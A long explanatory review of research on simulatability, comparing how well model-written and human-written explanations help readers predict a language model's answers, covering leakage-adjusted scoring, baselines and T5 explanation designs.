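# Do model-generated explanations help people predict a model's behaviour better than human-written ones?

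## What it means to predict a model from an explanation

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a system's outputs. Researchers can use it to grade the explanations that language models write for their answers. They show someone an explanation, ask how the model will answer another question, and check whether the prediction is correct. The same test works on explanations that people write, so researchers can also use it to compare model-written and human-written explanations.

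In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that Casablanca is in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country where for religious reasons people seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader must then predict from this explanation whether GPT-4 would also say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca. Anyone who takes the explanation seriously will predict yes, but GPT-4 answered no.

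In this example, GPT-4 is the explained system, the one whose answers somebody is trying to predict. The reader is the simulator, which can be a person or another language model. The text about pork is a self-explanation because GPT-4 wrote it to explain its own answer. The pork-belly question is a counterfactual question, a new question related to the one GPT-4 explained, and the simulator has to predict how GPT-4 will answer it.

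The facts in the Casablanca explanation are right and its steps follow. It is plausible, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as convincing to people. It fails the prediction test because GPT-4 did not apply the stated reason to the next pork product, and readers could not have known that from the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge from an explanation whether it matches the model's reasoning, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

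Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Nobody can directly observe that process in a form that can be compared with an English explanation, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) use prediction as the proxy, on the grounds that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Inferring faithfulness from prediction requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is a strong assumption, because the same answers can come from different reasoning, as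 when two pupils get the same sums right by different methods.

An explanation can be faithful without helping people predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful, but no human reader could predict anything from it. An unfaithful explanation can still help with prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical explanation tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. An explanation can also help people predict a model well while describing a bad policy. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". This is a poor safety rule, but if the explanation is accurate, an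 auditor knows exactly where the model will refuse too much and where too little.

### Two prediction tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed testing explanations by simulation. They thought that research on interpretable models relied too heavily on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted experiments. The experiments they listed for lay people included forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, as they first described it, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change in the input for the model to answer differently. For tests in real applications, they also asked for a comparison with how much explanations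 produced by people help other people with the same task.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tasks with undergraduates, who predicted the outputs of neural classifiers of film reviews and census records. They changed the counterfactual task by showing students an input that the experimenters had already edited and asking them to predict the classifier's output on it. This is easier to run at scale than having students invent the edits. Later work mostly uses this version, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term this way.

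Forward simulation has a weakness when the explanation concerns the same answer that the reader must predict. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about what marathon runners risk if they push themselves too hard. The model's explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", and one of the choices is "exhaustion", so a reader could pick it without seeing the question. This is label leakage, and it can make an empty explanation look as useful as an informative one. Hase and colleagues treat leakage as a measurement problem rather than a fault in the explanation itself, since people who explain an answer usually give it away too.

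Researchers have dealt with explanations that leak the model's answer in different ways. Hase and Bansal had students study explanations of some inputs and then predict the model's answers on others. Hase and colleagues tested predictions on the explained question itself, but used a score called leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) that gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight. Chen and colleagues used counterfactual questions and measured the share on which the answer a reader infers matches the model's actual answer, which they call simulation precision.

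Counterfactual questions pose an extra difficulty because the reader has to fill gaps in the explanation with outside knowledge. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Annotators disagreed about whether this explanation predicts the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did, since the model evidently compares lifespans, while others thought it did not, since the explanation gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues decided that the reader should predict an answer only when the explanation, combined with ordinary common sense, entails one, and they excluded all other questions. This rule relies on the reader's common sense, which may differ from the model's. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, the reader should expect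 it to answer yes for pigs. A model that does not class pigs as omnivores could answer no and seem to contradict its explanation, even though it has not.

### Why a baseline is needed

A reader who predicts 80% of a model's answers correctly after reading its explanations may have predicted 78% correctly without them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) shows how high this baseline can be when the reader, or simulator, is a language model. Language models were asked to predict the outputs of text classifiers from only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. They scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would have scored only 0.5. To reach 0.7, it had to share at least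 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Poché and colleagues think that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves and that the explanation shifts their answers only a little.

Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" blocks that shortcut, but in the same experiments it made leakage possible again. A dummy explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for beat every genuine method that explained the classifier through concepts.

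People and models can also make predictions with little effort by assuming that the explained system will repeat itself. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, call this anchoring and describe it as a common failure of language models acting as simulators. Their human participants see a yes/no question, the answer of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) and a follow-up question, and must predict the robot's next answer instead of giving their own. They do this once without the robot's explanation and once with it, and Hong and Roth credit the explanation only with the difference. Mayne and colleagues divide this difference by the largest gain that was still possible and call the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG). They also object that simulation precision has no baseline of predictions made without the explanation. The objection is sound, because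 high precision shows that readers predicted well but not how much the explanation helped them.

### Where models learned to explain

A year after Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal, researchers began to collect human explanations in bulk, largely so that models could learn to write their own. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). The first sentence in each pair is nearly always a photo caption, and the second is definitely true given the first (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Camburu and colleagues showed crowd workers such pairs with the correct label and asked why the label holds.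 For a caption about an adult holding a stick and a sentence about an adult walking away empty-handed, one worker explained that holding a stick implies using one's hands. A network that read only the explanation recovered the label 96.83% of the time, so the explanations leak the label heavily.

In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) did the same for CommonsenseQA and called the result CoS-E. CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), has 12,247 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One asks where on a river a person could hold up a cup to catch water. The answer is a waterfall, and the wrong choices include a bridge and a pebble. CoS-E's crowd workers were asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The wording is odd, because the "predicted output" was the correct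 answer from the dataset, not a model's prediction.

Rajani and colleagues trained a language model on these texts to produce two kinds of explanation, a distinction still in use. The model generates a reasoning explanation from the question alone, and a rationalizing explanation from the question and a given answer, in support of that answer. For today's models, which need only a prompt, the corresponding terms are chain of thought and post-hoc explanation.

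Both datasets make it easy to misjudge what a model has learned. Researchers at first graded a model's explanations by how closely they resembled the human ones, which favours plausible explanations. Hase and colleagues point out that if the correct answer is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A gets the better grade, even though it contradicts the model's answer.

*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, the dataset that supplied the Casablanca question and that Hong and Roth also use. It contains 2,780 yes/no questions whose wording does not mention the reasoning steps needed to answer them. To answer "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?", one has to think of where penguins live, what conditions they need, and whether Miami offers them. Crowd workers broke each question into such steps, but simulatability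 researchers mainly use the dataset as a source of questions for models to answer and explain.

### Three kinds of human-written explanation

The phrase "human-written explanation" has three meanings in this literature. A person may explain their own answer. Chen and colleagues used such explanations as their human comparison, and readers then had to predict the same person's further answers, not GPT-4's. A person may instead justify the correct answer in a dataset without reference to any model, as the crowd workers for e-SNLI and CoS-E did. Or a person may study a model and describe how it behaves, as researchers do when they write down what a single neuron responds to.

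A made-up classifier, with a flaw based on a real one, shows how much the choice matters. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the people who wrote SNLI's sentences often contradicted a caption by writing that somebody was sleeping or that nobody was there. A simple program that never saw the captions still labelled about 67% of the pairs correctly. Suppose a classifier answers "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains "sleeping" or "nobody", and otherwise answers sensibly.

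The classifier receives a real SNLI pair, a caption about a man inspecting a uniform and the sentence "The man is sleeping", and correctly answers "contradiction". The reader must then predict its answers to two new pairs. The first combines a caption about a man snoring on a bench with "The man is sleeping". The second combines a caption about a uniform hanging in an empty room with "Nobody is inspecting the uniform". The correct answer to both is "entailment", but the classifier answers "contradiction" each time. A reader with no explanation would expect correct answers, so both predictions would be wrong.

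| Explanation of the first answer | Whose answers the reader predicts | Right guesses |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's self-explanation: "Sentences about sleeping usually contradict the caption." | The classifier's | 1 of 2 |
| A crowd worker's justification of the correct label: "A man who is inspecting a uniform is awake." | The classifier's | 0 of 2 |
| A description by somebody who has studied the classifier: "It answers 'contradiction' when it finds 'sleeping' or 'nobody'." | The classifier's | 2 of 2 |
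| A person's account of their own answer: "I chose 'contradiction' because he must be awake to inspect anything." | That person's | 2 of 2 |

A model-written explanation helps readers predict the classifier more than a crowd worker's justification does, but less than a description by somebody who has studied the classifier. A person's explanation of their own answer also helps more than the model's, but only for predicting that person. When readers use it to predict the classifier, it helps no more than the crowd worker's justification.

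## Tests in which a trained model reads the explanations

In 2020 Hase and colleagues were the first to grade free-text explanations by how much they help a reader predict a model's answers. Their study was small by later standards. They trained separate versions of T5-Base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, as the explained systems, the models that wrote the explanations, and the simulator that predicted the explained systems' answers. The explained systems answered CommonsenseQA questions and labelled SNLI sentence pairs, and they learned to explain from the crowd workers' explanations in CoS-E and e-SNLI.

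Hase and colleagues trained a model to stand in for human readers because their score requires three predictions for every item, and SNLI's test set alone has 9,824 items. They would have preferred to use human experts, and they later compared the model's predictions with their own on a small sample.

### One simulator, three predictions

The simulator predicts the explained system's answer to each question three times: from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. The gap between the first two predictions shows what the explanation adds. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation counts as leaking the answer.

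Hase and colleagues trained a single network to make all three predictions, using the explained system's actual answers. For a random share of the items in each training batch, they deleted either the whole question or the whole explanation. Without this input dropout, the network relied so heavily on explanations that it did worse on bare questions than a network trained only on questions. That would have inflated the measured gain from every explanation, because the gain is measured against the question-only prediction.

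For SNLI, explanations alone made up 20% of the training weight, and the other two kinds of input made up 40% each. For CommonsenseQA, explanations alone had zero weight. The CommonsenseQA simulator was therefore not trained on explanations alone, which probably made its sorting of explanations into leaking and non-leaking ones less reliable.

### How leakage enters the score

For item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. Let bᵢ and kᵢ be the corresponding scores for predictions from the question alone and from the explanation alone. The effect of the explanation is aᵢ − bᵢ, which is 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it did not change whether the prediction was right.

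A crowd worker's explanation from CoS-E shows how an explanation can score −1. The question is when people buy more products, and the answer is "economic boom". The worker wrote only "being able to use", which is one of the wrong choices. The simulator predicted the answer correctly without this explanation and wrongly with it.

Hase and colleagues average the effects separately for the n₀ items whose explanations do not leak and the n₁ items whose explanations do. LAS is the plain mean of the two averages:

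LAS₀ = (1/n₀) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over the items with kᵢ = 0

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) · Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ), over the items with kᵢ = 1

LAS = ½ · (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose a model explains 100 answers, and 80 of the explanations leak. The numbers here are made up:

| Items | Right without the explanation | Right with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking | 68 (85%) | 76 (95%) | +10 points |
| 20 non-leaking | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) | −30 points |
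| All 100 | 82 (82%) | 84 (84%) | +2 points |

The explanations raise raw accuracy slightly, but LAS is (10 − 30) / 2 = −10 because the non-leaking explanations, which don't give the answer away, badly mislead the reader. Each non-leaking item moves LAS by 2.5 points, and each leaking item by only about 0.6.

The real data are more uneven than this. Measured with the simulator, about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E leak, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. Half of the human score on e-SNLI therefore comes from about 3% of the explanations. Some models' explanations leak even more often, so their non-leaking groups are very small and their scores are imprecise.

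Sorting explanations into two groups is crude, since an explanation can hint at an answer more or less strongly. Hase and colleagues also sorted them into between 2 and 100 groups by the simulator's estimated probability of the answer. The scores typically changed by less than one point.

### The scores

Each of the four types of model is either a rationalizing model (RA), which is given the answer it has to explain, or a reasoning model (RE), which is not. Each is also either serial-task (ST), with one model writing explanations and another reading them to choose an answer, or multi-task (MT), with a single model trained to do both. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% intervals.

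| Who wrote the explanations | Whose answers the simulator predicted | SNLI | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | People's | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| ST-RA (rationalizing, two models) | The model's | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| MT-RA (rationalizing, one model) | The model's | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| ST-RE (reasoning, two models) | The model's | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
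| MT-RE (reasoning, one model) | The model's | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

ST-RA comes closest to the crowd workers overall, and its intervals overlap with theirs on both datasets. MT-RA matches them on SNLI but not on CommonsenseQA. On CommonsenseQA, the simulator predicted 92.31% of the answers correctly with MT-RA's explanations, compared with 90.11% with human explanations of human answers, but MT-RA's LAS, which adjusts for leakage, is slightly negative.

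Ranking the models by how closely their explanations resemble human writing would have given a different order. On SNLI, MT-RE and ST-RA have nearly the same BLEU scores (19.54 and 20.94), which measure phrases shared with the human texts, but their LAS scores differ by more than 22 points.

Networks of this kind can behave differently when trained from different random starting values, so Hase and colleagues retrained everything twice more. The first run in each cell is the one in the table above.

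| Explanations | SNLI, runs 1 / 2 / 3 | CommonsenseQA, runs 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.31 / 1.68 / 5.34 | 14.73 / 15.46 / 16.16 |
| ST-RA | 6.74 / 4.93 / 5.14 | 10.32 / 7.24 / 13.43 |
| MT-RA | 4.34 / 2.12 / 2.21 | −1.31 / 0.32 / 6.33 |
| ST-RE | 0.55 / 1.19 / 1.35 | 3.76 / 1.82 / 2.46 |
| MT-RE | −15.83 / −5.55 / −4.66 | −7.07 / −5.38 / −3.53 |

On CommonsenseQA, the human explanations scored higher than ST-RA's in every run, by between 2.7 and 8.2 points. On SNLI, ST-RA's explanations scored higher in two runs and slightly lower in one. MT-RE's very low score on SNLI was partly due to chance, though the score was negative in all three runs.

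Changing the model that reads the explanations made a bigger difference to the human score. With RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, as the reader on SNLI, the human score fell from 4.31 to −1.09 ± 2.69. The explanations and human labels were unchanged, so the drop comes from the reader. ST-RA scored 4.74 ± 9.68, an interval too wide to support any ranking. Hase and colleagues also replaced the system being explained with a RoBERTa model for ST-RA, so its score does not isolate the effect of the reader.

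### Human explanations of human answers

In the human row, the T5 simulator used human explanations to predict human labels. In the other rows, it used a model's explanations to predict that model's answers. Hase and colleagues describe ST-RA as "roughly human-level", meaning that ST-RA's explanations help the simulator predict ST-RA's answers about as much as crowd workers' explanations help it predict the human labels. The comparison does not show whether ST-RA explains its answers better than a person could, because no person wrote explanations of those answers.

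The crowd workers' texts are rationalizing explanations too, because the workers were given the correct label rather than choosing it themselves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recounts that the e-SNLI workers first highlighted the words that mattered for the label and then wrote an explanation using those words. Camburu and colleagues also asked for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair, which may be why nearly all of them leak the label. They searched the collection for uninformative stock phrases and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that the search caught, but the models' explanations were not redone.

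*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) also used T5-Base readers, and its results appear to clearly favour human explanations. It measured how much explanations changed the readers' accuracy, without adjusting for leakage. Human explanations raised accuracy by 7.77 points on e-SNLI and 21.26 points on the version of CoS-E that Hase and colleagues used. Explanations from a T5 model that gives an answer and an explanation together lowered accuracy by 0.86 and 6.21 points, respectively.

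But these readers had to predict the dataset's correct answers, even when the explanation came from a model that had answered differently. The T5 got only 64.84% of the CoS-E questions right. When it clearly explained a wrong answer, a reader who followed the explanation predicted the model correctly but was marked wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from poor explanations or from poor answers. They used the correct answers because other experiments in the study added noise to the model until its output was often unusable. Their result shows that human explanations are better at leading a reader to the correct answer, but not whether they are better at helping a reader predict a model that makes mistakes.

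For human explanations, the two studies measured almost the same thing, because the human labels are the correct answers. Their readers reached nearly the same accuracy on CoS-E, 90.42% and 90.11%, so the leakage adjustment probably explains most of the difference between a gain of 21.26 points and an LAS of 14.73.

Comparing human and model explanations of the same model would mean giving the simulator a crowd worker's explanation and asking it to predict the model's answer. In the 2020 LAS study, ST-RA answered 68.84% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly. On the other 31%, the crowd worker's explanation would have supported an answer ST-RA did not give, so the simulator would probably have predicted poorly.

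*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) tested both crowd workers' explanations and the model's own, but its aim was to check scoring methods. It averaged the accuracy that readers reached with the crowd workers' explanations together with results for the model's own explanations and for the correct answer, so the average cannot show whether the crowd workers or the model explained the model better.

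### Three authors take the simulator's place

To check the T5 simulator, the LAS study's first three authors predicted the explained system's answers themselves on 600 items from both datasets, with explanations by crowd workers and by ST-RA. For each item, one author saw the question, another the explanation and another both, so nobody could remember an answer from an easier version. They made 1,800 predictions, covering less than 1% of the data. Unlike the T5, they were not trained beforehand on how the explained system tends to answer.

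On leakage, the authors and the T5 agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements were over explanations that the T5 had classed as non-leaking but from which the authors could name the answer. There were 87 of these among the 214 the T5 had classed as non-leaking. The non-leaking group makes up half of every LAS score, though it is often the smaller group. If many of its explanations leak to a human reader, the score separates leaking from non-leaking explanations less cleanly than the formula suggests.

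On whether an explanation helped, agreement was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.29:

| Effect on the T5's prediction | Hurt the authors | No change for the authors | Helped the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No change | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Summing the published counts by column gives 105 items on which the explanation helped the authors, 57 on which it hurt them and 438 on which it made no difference. These totals do not show how often explanations help in general, because Hase and colleagues chose the items to balance the T5's own categories. They also pooled crowd workers' and ST-RA's explanations, so the table cannot show which of the two helped human readers more.

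In the most common disagreement, an explanation changed the T5's prediction but not the authors'. In one CommonsenseQA item, John finds his old water hose near his car, and the reader must say where he found it. ST-RA generated the explanation that a "garage is the only place where you can find old water hoses". The T5 predicted "garage" only with this explanation, but a person can infer it from the car. Explanations that misled the T5 often did not mislead the authors. Explanations are therefore likely to help or mislead a T5 more than they would a person.

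The authors were better than the T5 at predicting human answers but worse at predicting model answers. The difference averaged 12.83 percentage points. The authors still matched the human labels on only 70% of the SNLI items and 72% of the CommonsenseQA items. A comparison that uses only T5s as readers may favour explanations of T5 models, although a reader that predicts better overall does not necessarily gain more from an explanation.

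### Readers that already know the answers

A pretrained simulator already has knowledge relevant to the task, which limits what any explanation can add. Chan and colleagues measured this limit by replacing the explanation with the model's answer. Their setup closely resembled the LAS simulator, with one pretrained T5 that read the question and another that read both the question and the supplied text.

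Even giving readers the answer raised their accuracy by only 9.10 points on e-SNLI and 18.60 on CoS-E. They could already predict most of the model's answers from the question, especially on e-SNLI. LAS weights items differently, so nine points is not a strict upper limit for the SNLI scores above, but it suggests that the scores for human explanations and ST-RA had little room to differ.

The gain from seeing the answer also depended on whether the model had answered correctly, differing by about 33 points between right and wrong answers on e-SNLI. This is probably because a reader model that is good at the task would usually predict the correct answer anyway, so seeing the answer helps much more when it is wrong. The difference is another obstacle to comparing the human row with the model rows, because only the human labels are correct by definition.

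Chan and colleagues propose using reader models with no pretraining. Giving these models the answer raised their accuracy by 54.77 points on e-SNLI and 23.83 on CoS-E, and the gain depended far less on how good the explained model was. To imitate such a reader with people, they shifted every letter in 50 CoS-E items one place along the alphabet. Five annotators then had to find patterns in the scrambled text without using their knowledge of English.

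This method cleanly measures how strongly a text points to an answer, but it leaves out much of what makes an explanation useful, because people understand explanations by combining them with what they know. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a reader without pretraining may reason less like the explained model. Their ideal explanation is also the answer alone, without reasons.

Readers that already know the right answer are still a problem in 2026. To address this, Poché and colleagues explicitly told prompted language models to simulate the classifier instead of solving the task, but this generally lowered the models' scores. They recommend testing on a larger share of the classifier's mistakes, where knowing the right answer does not help predict its output.

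### Explanations that only restate the answer

LAS limits the weight of leaking explanations to one half, but within that half it still gives them full credit for revealing the answer. To show the consequence, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, turned questions and their answers into plain statements. For example, "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" became "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They scored these statements as if they were explanations, alongside human explanations from ECQA, a later and more careful collection for CommonsenseQA.

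Human explanations got the highest LAS, ahead of three kinds of explanation from T5-Large. In two of those kinds, T5 explained answers it had chosen itself. In the third, it was given the correct answer to explain, so those explanations, like the human ones, argued for the correct label. But the empty restatements also got a high LAS. REV, the alternative score, measures how much more probable the answer becomes when a reader sees the explanation in addition to the restatement, so an explanation that adds nothing to the restatement should score about zero.

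Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, repeated the test with newer models on StrategyQA. Their T5-Base readers predicted the dataset's correct answers for every explanation, whoever wrote it. In percentage points, the LAS scores were:

| Text | LAS |
|---|---|
| Explanation by GPT-3.5 | 21.5 |
| Explanation by GPT-4 | 16.1 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 13.1 |
| Explanation by Llama 2 7B | 8.4 |
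| Explanation by Flan-T5 Large | 2.7 |
| Facts written by crowd workers | 2.4 |

The human texts were at a disadvantage because they listed relevant facts without the reasoning that connects them. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the listed facts are that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The models, however, received the correct answer and wrote an explanation for it. The test had only 229 items, so small differences in the table mean little, but a restatement scored more than ten points higher than the human facts, which is a clear reason to be wary of the score.

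When Jiang and colleagues added "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to the human facts, every text leaked. That made n₀ zero and LAS₀ undefined, so LAS could not be computed.

RORA tries to make the reader model ignore words in an explanation that give the answer away. A small model first finds these words, and a second model rewrites them to fit each possible answer. The reader then trains on all the versions, always with the correct answer as its target. Because the giveaway words no longer predict the correct answer, the reader learns to disregard them. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer over a reader that sees only the question.

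By this measure, the human facts scored 0.115, or 0.119 with the answer attached, and the restatement fell to 0.043. GPT-4's explanations scored 0.283 and GPT-3.5's scored 0.253, so both still beat the human facts when leakage counted for little. Unlike in the 2020 comparison, the human and model texts here have the same target, but that target is the correct answer, not any model's behaviour.

A simpler way to stop leaks is to remove the explanations before the test. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare this to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions. If the committee explains those decisions well, applicants should predict new ones better. A standard line about receiving too many applications reveals the outcome of that one case but doesn't help applicants predict others.

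Pruthi and colleagues gave a student model explanations only during training, then had it predict answers to new items without them. In one test, the explanations were passages that people had highlighted in film reviews to justify a positive or negative label, and the student predicted human labels. With 600 training reviews, the highlights raised the student's accuracy on new reviews from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain shrank to 2.9 points. Pruthi and colleagues also tested automatic methods for highlighting the words behind a model's decisions, and in those tests the student predicted the model's decisions.

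## Why explanations written to fit the answer helped and others misled

The four T5 designs in the 2020 study answered questions about equally well, with accuracy between 87.67% and 88.44% on SNLI and between 66.74% and 69.26% on CommonsenseQA. A plain T5 that gave no explanations scored 88.14% and 68.84%. The four designs also learned to explain from the same crowd-written explanations. The large differences in LAS therefore probably come from how each design connects its explanation to its answer.

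### Four ways to connect an explanation to an answer

MT-RE and MT-RA each use a single network for both jobs. A marker word at the start of the input tells the network whether to answer or to explain. Hase and colleagues trained it to minimize a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · L_LM

L_task is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct answer, and L_LM is high when it assigns a low probability to the crowd worker's explanation. Task accuracy was highest when α was 0.5, which weights the two losses equally.

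MT-RE runs twice on each question, once to answer and once to explain, and neither run uses the other's output. MT-RA works the same way, except that its explaining run also receives the answer the network just gave.

ST-RE, designed by Rajani and colleagues, uses two networks. The first writes an explanation from the question alone, and the second answers using both the question and the explanation.

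ST-RA also has a writer and an answerer, but the writer produces an explanation for every option. For a question with three options, it receives the question with the first option and writes a text in support of it, then does the same for the other two. The answerer reads three inputs s₁, s₂ and s₃, each containing the question and one of the explanations. It computes the probability of each option aᵢ from that option's own input and divides by the total:

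P(aᵢ) = p(aᵢ | sᵢ) / Σⱼ p(aⱼ | sⱼ)

The option with the highest value becomes the answer, and the text in support of it becomes the explanation that the simulator reads.

| Design | Order | What the writer sees | Can the explanation change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-RE | Two separate runs, in either order | The question | No |
| MT-RA | Answer, then explanation | The question and the model's answer | No |
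| ST-RE | Explanation, then answer | The question | Yes |
| ST-RA | One explanation per option, then answer | The question and one option | Yes |

The last column affects which kind of faithfulness is possible. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness (the answer depends on the explanation) from explanatory faithfulness (the explanation describes how the model decided). An MT-RA explanation comes after the answer, so it can't be causally faithful, but it could still describe the decision correctly.

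### One question, two networks

The CommonsenseQA item about John, who finds his old water hose near his car, has three options: garden shed, hardware store and garage. The outputs below are made up, but the steps match those in the two designs.

MT-RE returns "garage" in its answering run. In its explaining run, it receives the question and the options again, but not its answer. It has learned to produce the kind of text that crowd workers write, and the mention of a hose could easily lead to "people keep garden hoses in a shed". A simulator given only the question predicts "garage", because of the car. Given the explanation as well, it switches to "garden shed", which is wrong, so the item scores −1. The simulator also predicts "garden shed" from the explanation alone, so the explanation counts as non-leaking.

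MT-RA also answers "garage", but it writes its explanation with that answer in its input and produces something like "people park their cars in a garage". A simulator can name the answer from this explanation alone, so the explanation leaks the answer. The simulator also predicts correctly when it sees the question and explanation together. The item scores 0 if the simulator would have guessed "garage" without the explanation, and 1 if it would not.

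Hase and colleagues' own diagnosis fits this. They trace MT-RE's low score to its non-leaking explanations, which tend to mislead the simulator.

Chen and colleagues, who posed the Casablanca question, later produced the same failure on purpose. They took StrategyQA questions that a prompted model had answered correctly and made the model explain the answer it had not chosen. Readers then used these explanations to predict the model's answers to related yes/no questions. Simulation precision was 83.4% with normal explanations and 38.2% with the forced ones, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model also wrote the forced explanations to fit an answer, but they misled readers because it was not the answer the model had chosen.

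### Why ST-RE does little harm and little good

ST-RE writes its explanations from the question alone, as MT-RE does, yet its LAS is slightly above zero in every run. Hase and colleagues found that its explanations tend to leak on questions where the model's answer is already easy to guess. For example, given only the caption about a soccer game and the sentence "Some men are playing a sport", ST-RE can easily produce "soccer is a sport", which points to "entailment". But the simulator would have predicted "entailment" anyway, so the explanation adds nothing. On hard questions, where a hint would help more, ST-RE often can't determine which answer to support.

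ST-RE probably also avoids MT-RE's failure because its answerer reads the explanation before choosing. If the writer argues for the garden shed, the answerer may choose the garden shed too. The simulator then predicts correctly by following the same bad argument to the same answer.

If so, an explanation written before the answer should do well when the answer depends on it. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this in *REV*. They trained two versions of T5-Large to produce an answer and an explanation in one continuous output, one answering first and the other explaining first. On the ECQA explanations for CommonsenseQA, the explain-first version got the higher LAS. The simulator predicted each version's own answers.

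Other measures favoured the answer-first version. It had the higher REV score on all four datasets tested, and crowd workers who rated 230 ECQA items preferred it. The raters judged whether the explanation justified the answer and how much information it added, not whether it helped to predict the model. Chen and colleagues had expected the explain-first version to be less consistent. It picks the most probable of the listed options instead of freely writing an answer, which can raise accuracy but weakens the link between answer and explanation.

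### ST-RA writes its explanations before it has an answer

MT-RA rationalizes in the usual sense, choosing an answer and then generating an explanation to justify it. ST-RA first generates an explanation for every possible answer, then uses them all to choose one, and presents the explanation for the chosen answer as its reason. That explanation was written to fit the answer, but it may also have influenced the choice.

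This could explain why ST-RA scored higher than MT-RA in all three runs on both datasets. ST-RA has an explanation for each answer option and outputs the one that a T5 rated as best supporting its option when read with the question. The simulator is another T5 of the same size, so the same explanations are likely to sway its predictions. MT-RA generates only one explanation, and no other model checks its quality.

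It is unclear how much the explanations influence ST-RA's answers. On CommonsenseQA, ST-RA was exactly as accurate as the plain T5. The two models may have got different questions right, or the answerer may have made little use of the explanations. Swapping the explanations between options and counting how many answers change would measure their influence.

### Does the advantage depend on how LAS handles leakage?

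The score itself may favour explanations a model writes to fit its answer. The calculations below are inferences from the published figures, not findings by Hase and colleagues.

One problem is precision. LAS is the mean of two group averages, so its variance is roughly

Var(LAS) ≈ ¼ · (σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁)

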